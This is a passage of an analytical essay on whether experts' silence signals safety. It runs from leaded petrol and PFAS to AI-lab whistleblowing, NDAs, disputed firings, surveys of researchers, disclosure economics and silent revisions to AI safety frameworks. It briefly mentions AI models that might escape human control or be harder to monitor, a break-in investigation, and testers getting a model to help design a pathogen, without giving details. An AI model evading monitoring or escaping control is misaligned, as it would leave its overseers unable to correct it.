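This was an observational study, so it couldn't exclude every other explanation, but problems rose steadily with the amount of lead, which was hard to reconcile with a threshold far above the children's exposure. According to PBS's *The Man Who Warned the World About Lead*, researchers had previously thought lead poisoning was a short-term problem that doctors could easily treat. Needleman suffered for his findings too. In *The Case of Deborah Rice* (Needleman, 2008), he wrote that scientists who find harm in a profitable compound risk accusations of misconduct.

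The US phase-out had begun before the tooth study. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits in February 1972. The agency had decided that the law did not require irrefutable evidence of harm, which reversed Kehoe's rule. Hanson, the official who wrote the proposal, still struggled to find scientists who would support it in public. Catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases but are ruined by lead, also helped the phase-out, because most new American cars had them from 1975 and so needed unleaded petrol. A court upheld the EPA's limits in 1976, and leaded petrol had largely disappeared from the US market ten years later.

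The results of the phase-out contradicted Kehoe's theory. Between 1976 and 1980, as the use of lead in petrol fell, the average lead level in Americans' blood dropped by more than a third. If most of that lead had been natural, the level would have stayed roughly the same.

In 2022 Michael McFarland, Mathew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 each on average. They took children's blood lead levels from national surveys, used petrol consumption to estimate the levels for the years before the surveys began, and applied published figures for how much IQ falls as blood lead rises. The total is an approximate measure of the harm done by leaded petrol, because it includes lead from paint and pipes and because the blood lead levels for the early years are estimates.

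### What an outsider could have seen

Hamilton and Henderson recognised the danger at the start and described it correctly. The effective challenges that came later were also from people the industry did not fund. The silence in between had much to do with who paid for the studies and who bore the burden of proof. Limited technology also contributed. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* notes that few laboratories could measure small amounts of lead until the late 1960s.

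Most historians of the episode are critics of the industry, and some have a personal stake. Rosner testifies for plaintiffs in pollution lawsuits, and Needleman took part in the dispute he wrote about in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998). This is a reason to be cautious about their views of people's motives, but the contracts, the conference transcript and the committee's warning don't depend on those views.

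An outsider in 1950 could not have known about the veto over the Bureau of Mines, Hayhurst's consultancy or the private letters, because historians did not find them in archives until much later. But several warning signs were public. Newspapers reported in April 1925 that Henderson had objected to the Ethyl Corporation paying for the government's research. The 1926 committee asked in print for further independent studies, so anyone could have checked a few years later whether the government had done them.

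Outsiders could also tell how few laboratories were doing the research. Kehoe told the Senate in 1966 that his laboratory had done most of the research on lead in the general population, with money from the makers and distributors of the additives. One Public Health Service official called it "extremely unusual" for a single small group to do all the research on a medical subject. Even if hundreds of doctors had repeated Kehoe's conclusions, their agreement would have added little to the evidence from his laboratory.

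Government reports contained similar clues. The U.S. Public Health Service (1959) published a committee's report on a proposal to raise the maximum amount of the additive from three to four cubic centimetres per gallon. The report's table of contents lists a memorandum prepared by the tetraethyl lead industry and abstracts supplied by the Ethyl Corporation, so even a reader who knew no chemistry could see that much of the committee's evidence had come from the industry.

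These signs showed that a lack of warnings was weak evidence that leaded petrol was safe, but they did not show that it was dangerous. Before Patterson, the published record gave little reason to think that anyone without a financial interest had studied the hazard with a method that could have found it. An outsider can ask whether anyone has done so for AI, although the pressures inside AI companies are not identical.

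## Why AI practitioners may hold back or speak up

The third premise of the argument from silence is that practitioners who recognised a serious danger would say so. But a contract, concern for their career or a wish to think well of their own work can stop them. These pressures have limits, because no company controls research on AI as the lead industry controlled research on lead. AI researchers work for universities, governments and rival firms, and a good one who loses a job can usually find another. Other pressures make people sound more worried than they are.

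### Contracts and shares

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing the vested equity they had already earned in the company. Signatories were also forbidden to mention that the agreement existed, so they could not explain their silence without breaking the agreement. According to The Information, whistleblowers asked the US financial regulator to investigate, and OpenAI has since removed the policy.

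While those terms applied, the silence of someone who had signed them was almost worthless as evidence, because they would have said nothing about the company whether they had left in alarm or for unrelated reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. He kept his shares when the company backed down.

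The following month, 13 people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. They argued that whistleblower law mostly protected people who reported crimes, and that few laws covered the risks that worried them. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism over risk, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

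Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the whistleblowers had called OpenAI reckless without giving many details. They may have had nothing more specific to say, or the confidentiality agreements they objected to in their letter may have stopped them. Readers couldn't tell which, so the letter was weak evidence about the danger but fairly good evidence that some insiders felt unable to speak.

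AI companies can restrain employees by limiting what they publish, as well as through contracts. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. Miles Brundage, who led an OpenAI team preparing for AGI, resigned in October 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that he thought the company's limits on what he could publish had become too restrictive. Both men had chosen to leave OpenAI, which could bias their accounts, but they had little to gain by inventing the same complaint.

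Staff who trust their managers can also raise concerns with them. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI can dismiss most of its employees at will, that they could then lose large future payouts, and that its whistleblowing channel runs through the legal team that would have to defend the company. One insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for firms to publish their whistleblowing policies, knew little about their company's procedures and found it "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". When the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group that supports employees who raise concerns, campaigned for companies to publish these policies, one AI company responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

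### Three dismissals and two accounts

OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the end of September 2026, and the company and the researchers disagree about why. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, managed safety projects. The three say she coined the term "pacing" that lab employees used in their July statement.

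OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that the three had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It did not disclose what they had done. OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

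The three give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, in conversation and without details, that he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied having shared its intellectual property.

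Wang's case was about her access to an executive's email. In a joint letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni explained that she had been given access for recruiting and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about AI models that would be harder to monitor, and said the story had damaged their own work.

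An outsider can't tell who is right. Companies do have to dismiss people who are careless with secrets, and lawyers often advise them to give no details, but a company looking for a pretext would also be vague. The effect on future warnings depends less on the true reason than on what the remaining staff believe. Employees who have read both accounts and still don't know which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer of them, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Korbak and colleagues made this point, writing that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

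They also wrote in their letter that until that week OpenAI staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that 394 employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier". If staff were that free to speak, fear explains less of the silence at OpenAI before October 2026 than of any silence since. Their description is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's and Brundage's, unless OpenAI tolerated disagreement inside the company while restricting what its researchers published, in which case the public may not have heard that disagreement.

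### What California's law protects

Until recently, an employee in California who reported a dangerous AI project had little protection unless the project was illegal. According to LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), existing law stops employers from retaliating against people who report legal violations to a government agency or inside the company. Training a model that might escape human control does not necessarily break any law. LawAI suggested also protecting people who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, a standard that already applied to federal employees.

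SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or using contracts to prevent such reports. The threshold for a catastrophe is low, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

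The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models and comes across something alarming may not qualify. It also covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate, which excludes reports to journalists and to outside evaluators such as METR.

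SB 53 makes a worried employee more likely to tell somebody, but it doesn't make the public much more likely to hear about it. The attorney general could receive a dozen reports in a year when employees say little publicly. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of these reports, which will give outsiders their first rough count.

### How often people speak up at work

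Although AI companies are unusual, reluctance to speak up at work is common. For a 2003 paper, *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in several industries. Of these, 85% remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Fear of being seen as troublemakers and damaging relationships was one of the most common reasons. Many also thought that speaking up would change nothing.

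In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Amy Edmondson studied unwritten rules that employees follow even when nobody has threatened them. One is that you shouldn't raise a problem without solid data or a solution. That rule strongly discourages anyone worried about catastrophic AI risk from speaking up, because the systems they fear mostly don't exist yet and nobody has a solution.

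Larger surveys give a rough base rate. In 2011 the Ethics Resource Center, an American non-profit, found that 65% of US employees who had seen misconduct reported it, usually to a supervisor. Of those who reported it, 22% believed they had suffered retaliation, and only 18% told anyone outside the company. So about 12% of employees who saw misconduct reported it outside the company (65% × 18%). The figure for a speculative danger is presumably lower, because nobody has clearly broken a rule.

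A 12% chance per person is compatible with the third premise. If 20 people independently saw the same problem, the chance that at least one would go outside the company is 1 − 0.88^20, or about 92%. Ordinary timidity can therefore keep most individuals quiet while someone at the company still speaks up, unless something they share, such as OpenAI's exit agreement, stops them all. For the same reason, it matters whether the October firings frightened three people's close colleagues or the whole research staff.

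People who speak up usually raise their concerns internally first. AIWI reviewed six cases of named whistleblowers in technology and AI, including Timnit Gebru, whom Google pushed out in a dispute over AI ethics research, and Shane Jones, who raised concerns about violent and sexualised pictures from a Microsoft image generator. All six had used internal channels before going outside the company, so the public heard later than it might have. The company changed something in every case, but cases in which nothing changed are less likely to become known.

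### What researchers think their colleagues think

Researchers outside the frontier labs rarely have to worry about an exit agreement, but they may worry about looking foolish. Many of them may privately take catastrophe seriously while wrongly believing that the others don't, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. If this were common in AI, the field's silence would hide a lot of private concern, and if a few people spoke up, others might follow.

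In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) tested something very close to this. They asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed with a series of statements, and then what share of researchers they thought would agree.

| Statement | Average guess | Actually agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
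| The development, benefits and risks of AGI should be a significant priority for the field | 56% | 58% |
| Automation through AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution | 57% | 73% |
| Most research published in the field is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
| Scaling up existing methods will solve practically any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |
| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 53% | 82% |

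The researchers' average guess about their colleagues' views on catastrophe was almost exactly right. They misjudged one another badly on other subjects, above all on scaling, where they thought about half the field held what was actually a minority view. Michael and colleagues suggest that people who think most research is dubious may be less likely to criticise it in public. So pluralistic ignorance was possible in the field, but there doesn't seem to have been much of it about catastrophic risk in 2022.

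The average guess can be accurate even when individual guesses are wrong. Across all the questions, a typical guess missed by around 20 percentage points, so some researchers must have thought hardly anyone shared their worry while others thought most people did. The sample was also small and skewed. The 327 respondents were about 5% of the researchers Michael and colleagues wanted to reach, 73% worked in universities and 58% were in the United States. More than a third found the survey through Twitter, where people may have a better idea of what their colleagues think. Several respondents objected that nuclear war was too strong a comparison, so a milder question would have found more concern.

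Still, this is the only direct test, and it counts against a popular explanation for the field's silence, that researchers don't realize how many of their colleagues are worried. If they already knew, a few public statements would not have revealed a hidden majority. Stigma could keep researchers quiet even if they know that 36% of their colleagues agree, because some of the 64% who don't will review their papers and decide on their promotions.

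### Wanting the work to be harmless

Surveys can't detect worries that people have hidden from themselves. Yoshua Bengio had come across the arguments for catastrophic risk well before he began warning about it in 2023. He has since said that he wanted to feel good about his research, and that people tend to push away the suggestion that their life's work could be destructive. He says ChatGPT and the thought of what AI might mean for his children and grandson led him to take the arguments seriously.

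A researcher in this position would sincerely say, even in confidence, that they weren't worried, so they aren't keeping quiet about anything. Motivated reasoning therefore weakens the second premise, that practitioners would recognise a danger, more than it weakens the third. Better whistleblower laws or anonymous surveys wouldn't correct it. Motivated reasoning also affects academics with secure jobs, who otherwise have the least reason to hold back.

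Bengio's explanation is one person's account of his own past, given after he had changed his mind, and someone who now thinks the danger is obvious will look for a reason why he missed it. He may just have judged that very capable AI was far off, a respectable view at the time. The same bias also affects people on the other side, since a researcher who has spent ten years trying to prevent an AI catastrophe wouldn't want to learn that none was coming.

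### Who leaves and who stays

Even if nobody hid their views, a company's current employees would be a filtered sample of everyone who has worked there. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 300 are worried about catastrophe. Each year 20% of the worried ones leave, compared with 5% of the others, and the lab hires nobody. After three years about 154 of the remaining 754 are worried, so the share has fallen from 30% to about 20% without anyone changing their mind.

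OpenAI shows signs of this filter. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that about half of the staff who worked on AGI safety there had left within months. Jacob Coxon, another worried employee, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and the following month Bengio urged everyone who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. If many take that advice, fewer people at the labs will voice concern, and outsiders might mistake this for reassurance.

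However, anyone counting departures as warnings about catastrophe should first check why each person left. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* describes three employees in early 2026, none of whom was clearly giving such a warning. A researcher resigned over advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared could lead to users being manipulated. OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". An engineer wrote of finally feeling an "existential threat" from AI, but seems to have meant the loss of jobs.

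Fear of AI also draws some people into frontier labs, because they want careful people to build a technology they think is dangerous. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic largely for that reason, and its staff signed "Pacing the Frontier" at about three times the rate of OpenAI's staff. Students who fear AI may choose another subject, or may choose AI to make it safer, and nobody knows which effect is larger in universities.

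Leaving a company can make it easier to speak freely and be believed, though. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Brundage hoped to be more persuasive at a non-profit, because warnings "are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry". Following a group of lab staff over several years, including those who leave, would therefore give a better picture of what they think than asking only current staff.

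### Reasons to sound the alarm

Warning about catastrophic AI risk also has rewards. Coxon's warnings drew the attention of lawmakers and others far outside AI, as NPR reported. A researcher who resigned and said the risk was low would not get the same attention. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe also pay for research posts, fellowships and organisations that would have no purpose if the risk were negligible. According to Scientific American, critics think the preoccupation with catastrophe draws attention and regulation away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and invasions of privacy.

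People in safety circles also influence one another. The Summit on Existential Security invited people who already largely agreed. Several talks and some of the most widely read memos there stressed the danger of people using AI to seize power. Attendees then favoured work on that danger, but a poll can't show whether they were judging the arguments or following respected colleagues.

These are reasons to raise *f*, the chance of a warning whatever the facts, and so to give warnings less weight. Warnings still deserve some weight, because researchers funded by a worried donor can still be right. University researchers who apply for industry grants have the opposite incentive, and nobody has measured which incentive is stronger.

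### Are the executives selling something?

The best-known objection to AI companies' warnings is that the warnings are good for business. A firm that says its product could end the world is also advertising how powerful the product is. Warnings may also lead to regulation, such as licences and audits that a rich company can easily afford but that could ruin a small competitor. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Critics on the left have made this argument against the AI companies, as have Yann LeCun and the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance.

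If warning about AI risk were good for business, more companies should have been doing it, but until recently most large technology companies dismissed the risk. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook was asked whether fears of an AI takeover were valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called such fears "overhyped" in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. That same year, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven in the New Yorker. Google, OpenAI and Meta also opposed SB 1047, a California bill for stricter AI safety rules that the governor vetoed in 2024. Companies that were frightening the public in order to get regulated would have supported the bill.

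Other AI companies played down the risk of extinction while the heads of the frontier labs were warning of it. This is evidence against an industry-wide plot to exaggerate the risk, but it is weaker evidence that the frontier labs weren't exaggerating for their own gain. Warnings may help a small company attract investors and recruits by making its work sound momentous, but they may not help a large company that needs to reassure its customers.

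In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI company to promote, which suggests that he meant it. By November 2023, when OpenAI had a very successful product on the market, he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. In his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, the only drawback he specified was disruption to jobs. He may have changed his mind as he learned more, but if commercial pressure contributed to the change, it made him sound calmer.

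In 2026 the heads of the leading labs became more alarmed again, and more specific. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. In November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

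The old reply that technology executives play the risk down is therefore out of date for the companies that matter most. It may still apply to some others, such as Nvidia and Amazon, which signed the July letter defending open-weight models, though a company can support open models without thinking AI is safe. The charge of regulatory capture is also more plausible than it was in 2023, when the executives signed a sentence about priorities. They now want rules, and rules that slow every company equally would help the leaders stay ahead.

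However, a government that could block risky training could also block Anthropic's. An executive who only wanted to hamper competitors could have asked for a policy less dangerous to their own company. The 2026 statements are some evidence that these executives are worried, but weaker evidence that they are right, since most of them said similar things before today's systems existed.

### Whose silence and whose speech tell us most

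A person's warning can be very informative even though their silence is not. The table compares three imaginary practitioners, with invented probabilities.

| | Warns if the hazard is serious | Warns if it is not | A warning multiplies the odds by | Silence multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive with a company to promote | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Employee who would lose shares by speaking | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.91 |
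| Secure academic who has studied the question | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.53 |

If the starting probability is 10%, the employee's warning raises it to about 53%, while the employee's silence lowers it only to 9.2%. The executive's warning or silence changes the estimate little. Only the academic's silence lowers it much, because the academic has looked into the risk, would lose little by speaking and has no particular reason to exaggerate.

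Warnings deserve most weight when they go against the speaker's interests. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose a fortune, and Bengio had to admit that he had been wrong about his own field. An Anthropic employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier" was agreeing with their employer and chief executive, so a signature from someone at Meta is probably stronger evidence. Reassurance can also go against the speaker's interests. If a specialist in catastrophic risk concluded that the danger was small, even though this meant their own job was no longer needed, that would be strong evidence of safety.

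Hardly any silent practitioners resemble the academic in the table. University researchers are mostly free to speak, but many of them know little about the arguments, and those who depend on industry grants are less free than they look. Lab staff have seen the most capable systems but face the strongest pressures, which have probably grown at OpenAI since October. Outside evaluators come closest to having both access and independence. But METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, needed OpenAI's permission to examine its records of the Hugging Face break-in, and they described their investigation as brief.

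## When silence is itself bad news

Silence from someone who could easily prove that their product is safe can be evidence of danger. This is one of the cases the 1 − *w* rule leaves out. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the reasoning for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box can hold from 0 to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may leave the box unlabelled or write something vague, but may not lie. A buyer who reads "at least six" should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, an unlabelled box is probably empty.

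### How disclosure unravels

Suppose buyers know that a firm has tested its new bicycle helmet, and the firm can publish the result at no cost. Buyers think the helmet is equally likely to be good, fair or poor, and they would pay $90 for a good one, $60 for a fair one and $30 for a poor one.

1. If the firm stayed silent whatever the result, buyers would pay the average, $60. A firm with a good helmet would do better to publish and charge $90.
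2. Buyers can work this out, so they take silence to mean that the helmet is fair or poor, and offer $45. A firm with a fair helmet would now do better to publish and charge $60.
3. That leaves only a firm with a poor helmet, which gains nothing by publishing. Buyers who hear nothing offer $30.

Economists call this unravelling. Silence alone has raised the probability that the helmet is poor from one in three to certainty.

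The result is fairly obvious when many sellers compete, because good sellers want to stand out. Grossman found, more surprisingly, that it also holds for a monopolist who will never deal with the same customers again. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can hide facts but not misstate them. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

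### Where the unravelling stops

Claims are often hard to prove. Grossman had in mind facts that are easy to state and check, such as the weight of a diamond. But a patient might need four years of medical school to understand a doctor's research on ulcers. The doctor could easily say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody could check it.

If the helmet firm had to pay $20 for a certificate that buyers would believe, it would still buy one for a good helmet, since it would keep $70. It wouldn't buy one for a fair helmet, since it would keep only $40, which is less than the $45 it could get by staying silent. Buyers who heard nothing would then know that the helmet wasn't good, but not whether it was fair or poor.

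Grossman showed that a warranty can signal quality when sellers can't demonstrate it. A carmaker may be unable to prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers should be suspicious if it won't. Warranties are little help with human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

The silent party may also have no evidence, a problem the economist Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality test is occasionally inconclusive. If the test shows the product is bad, the seller says nothing, and buyers can't tell whether the result was bad or the test was inconclusive. If there is a 50% chance that the helmet test produced no result, silence raises the probability of a poor helmet from 33% to only 50%. If that chance is 90%, silence raises it to 36%.

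Milgrom made explicit that full unravelling requires buyers to be able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the facts a salesman chooses to report. This condition is demanding because it is much easier to verify a test result than to verify that there are no others.

### Whether people are suspicious enough

Unravelling also requires listeners to draw the right conclusion from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a laboratory game. One player, the sender, privately saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, while senders earned more when the guesses were high. If everyone reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom assumed, senders would reveal every number above 1, and receivers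 would guess 1 whenever the sender said nothing.

Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on how they had done, so withholding bad news made sense. For example, a sender with a 2 gains by staying silent if the receiver will guess 3.

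In the study by Young and colleagues, people did treat a finance minister's silence about tax reforms as a bad sign. The two results are compatible, because people can correctly see silence as a bad sign and still infer too little from it. The need for feedback is more worrying for AI, because someone who buys helmets or plays 40 rounds of a game can learn what silence usually means, but the public has no series of AI catastrophes to learn from.

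### What Exxon and the makers of PFAS knew

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared all available global warming projections documented by scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Most of the projections were accurate, and they were at least as skilful as those of independent academic and government models. The company's scientists also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age. In a conference summary of the work, Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes (2023) concluded that by the 1980s the company knew how much warming its products were likely to cause.

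ExxonMobil's public statements were very different. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran accuses the company of exaggerating uncertainties and feigning ignorance about when human-caused warming would be measurable. The company has maintained that such accusations are false. Much of this was misleading reassurance rather than silence, but Supran says the company did stay silent about the possibility that climate change would leave it with fossil fuels it couldn't sell.

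However, academic and government scientists were making projections similar to Exxon's, so outsiders didn't need the company to tell them about global warming. They depended much more on manufacturers in the case of PFAS, a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals that build up in people's bodies. Companies have sold PFAS since the 1940s, but the public evidence that they were toxic dates only from the late 1990s. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compares formerly secret industry documents with the public health literature to find out why that evidence took so long to appear.

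As with leaded petrol, the companies selling PFAS were best placed to study the hazard. DuPont and 3M carried out or paid for much of the early research, according to *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*. In the 1970s, 3M's researchers found two of the chemicals, PFOS and PFOA, in fish. DuPont learned early on from one of its plants that PFAS could contaminate local drinking water. Neither discovery led to a serious effort to understand and control the spread of the chemicals, and the companies were remarkably late to disclose what they knew.

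Grossman's reasoning would have been little use to a customer in 1980, because people can hold an unpublished test against a company only if they know, or at least suspect, that the company ran it. Outsiders who hadn't heard of the fish studies would have taken 3M's silence to mean that it had nothing to report. In Dye's analysis, a seller with a bad result benefits from buyers' uncertainty in the same way.

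Historians know about both cases because internal documents became public. A company whose private tests found nothing wrong wouldn't have caused a scandal, so these examples don't show how often silent companies are hiding a danger.

### What AI developers disclose

The reasoning applies to an AI company that has tested a model for dangerous abilities and could publish the result but doesn't. Outsiders often have good reason to think such tests exist, because many leading developers have published safety frameworks in which they commit to testing their models and say what they will do if one proves dangerous.

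Even then, "assume the worst" means assuming the worst result the test could realistically have given. If a company won't say whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, a reader might reasonably suspect that it can, but the silence gives no reason to think the model is about to escape human control.

Publishing can also cause harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a trade-off between transparency, which lets outsiders hold a company to account, and secrecy, which keeps information from people who would use it to cause harm. A detailed account of how testers got a model to design a pathogen could help someone else do the same. That is a good reason to withhold the method, but a weaker reason to withhold the result or to refuse to let an independent evaluator check it confidentially.

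Companies publish many evaluation results, but outsiders can't easily verify them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. Developers tended to disclose evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the test questions.

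AI companies' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that the 2025 edition changed the indicators, so part of the fall may come from the new criteria. Many of the indicators also concern training data, computing power and how people use the models, so a low score doesn't mean a company is hiding a failed safety test.

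Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index. If disclosure had unravelled, companies would have kept revealing more until only the worst were silent. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses. Perhaps business customers ask harder questions than people who use a free chatbot, which would fit Grossman's account, but the index can't show whether that explains the high scores.

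The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent comparison that focuses on safety. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute also sent the companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record.

| Company | Answered the survey | Information sharing | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | B− | C+ |
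| Google DeepMind | Yes | B− | C+ |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D | F |
| xAI | No | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | D− | F |
| Mistral | No | D− | F |

The four companies that didn't answer also had the four lowest overall grades. This looks like what Grossman would predict, but the comparison is partly circular, because answering the survey is itself an indicator for information sharing and reviewers had less evidence about companies that didn't answer. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which measures agreement with a campaign more than openness. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. The reviewers included Stuart Russell and David Krueger, both publicly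 worried about that risk.

Companies also publish long reports in which a bad result can be hard to find. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts about a product. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Someone who reads only a launch announcement might likewise assume that any safety test results it omits are no better than the worst one it includes, if the tests are roughly comparable and the company could have included the missing results.

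### Silent changes to safety promises

Changes to AI companies' safety frameworks provide a direct test of whether the companies are quieter about bad news. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of the frameworks with the companies' own explanations of what had changed. Zhu counted 392 changes that mattered across eight revisions that came with an explanation. For 64% of these changes, readers couldn't have learned from the explanation that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure was 30% under a more lenient standard that accepted a mention of the general type of commitment.

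In one case, Google DeepMind set a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version of the threshold dropped the example and referred only to "historical rates", while the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

By the stricter standard, companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened or removed a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Silence was therefore only slight evidence that a change was for the worse. Excluding newly added commitments, 78% of all changes were weakenings or removals, compared with 82% of unidentified changes. The difference is small because companies also failed to identify about half of their improvements.

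Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to conceal the changes, since the people who write these explanations may just be more enthusiastic about the new measures. AI models did much of the coding, and no human apart from Zhu checked it independently. Two other models recoded a sample and produced somewhat different totals but the same overall pattern.

California and the European Union now require developers to explain changes to their frameworks, but neither requires them to list every commitment that has changed. Zhu argues that both should. A complete list would make later omissions much more suspicious, because a company could no longer plausibly say it had only meant to summarise.

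### Why the reasoning doesn't fit academics

Unlike a company with an unpublished test, a university researcher who says nothing about catastrophic AI risk has no result to hide. A researcher who thinks the risk is small also has no easy way to prove it. For nearly all academics, then, silence is no more a sign of danger than of safety.

The reasoning doesn't apply to most frontier-lab employees either. They may have seen the results, but their employer decides whether to publish them, so any suspicion should fall on the company, not its engineers.

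Even a company can't be expected to disclose evidence that it has no way of getting. It can publish what happened when testers tried to get a particular model to help with a cyberattack, but it can't prove that no future system will ever cause a catastrophe. Critics who treat the absence of that proof as a sign of guilt are misapplying Grossman's argument, which assumes that sellers can check the quality of what they sell.

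## Warnings heard and not acted on: antibiotic resistance

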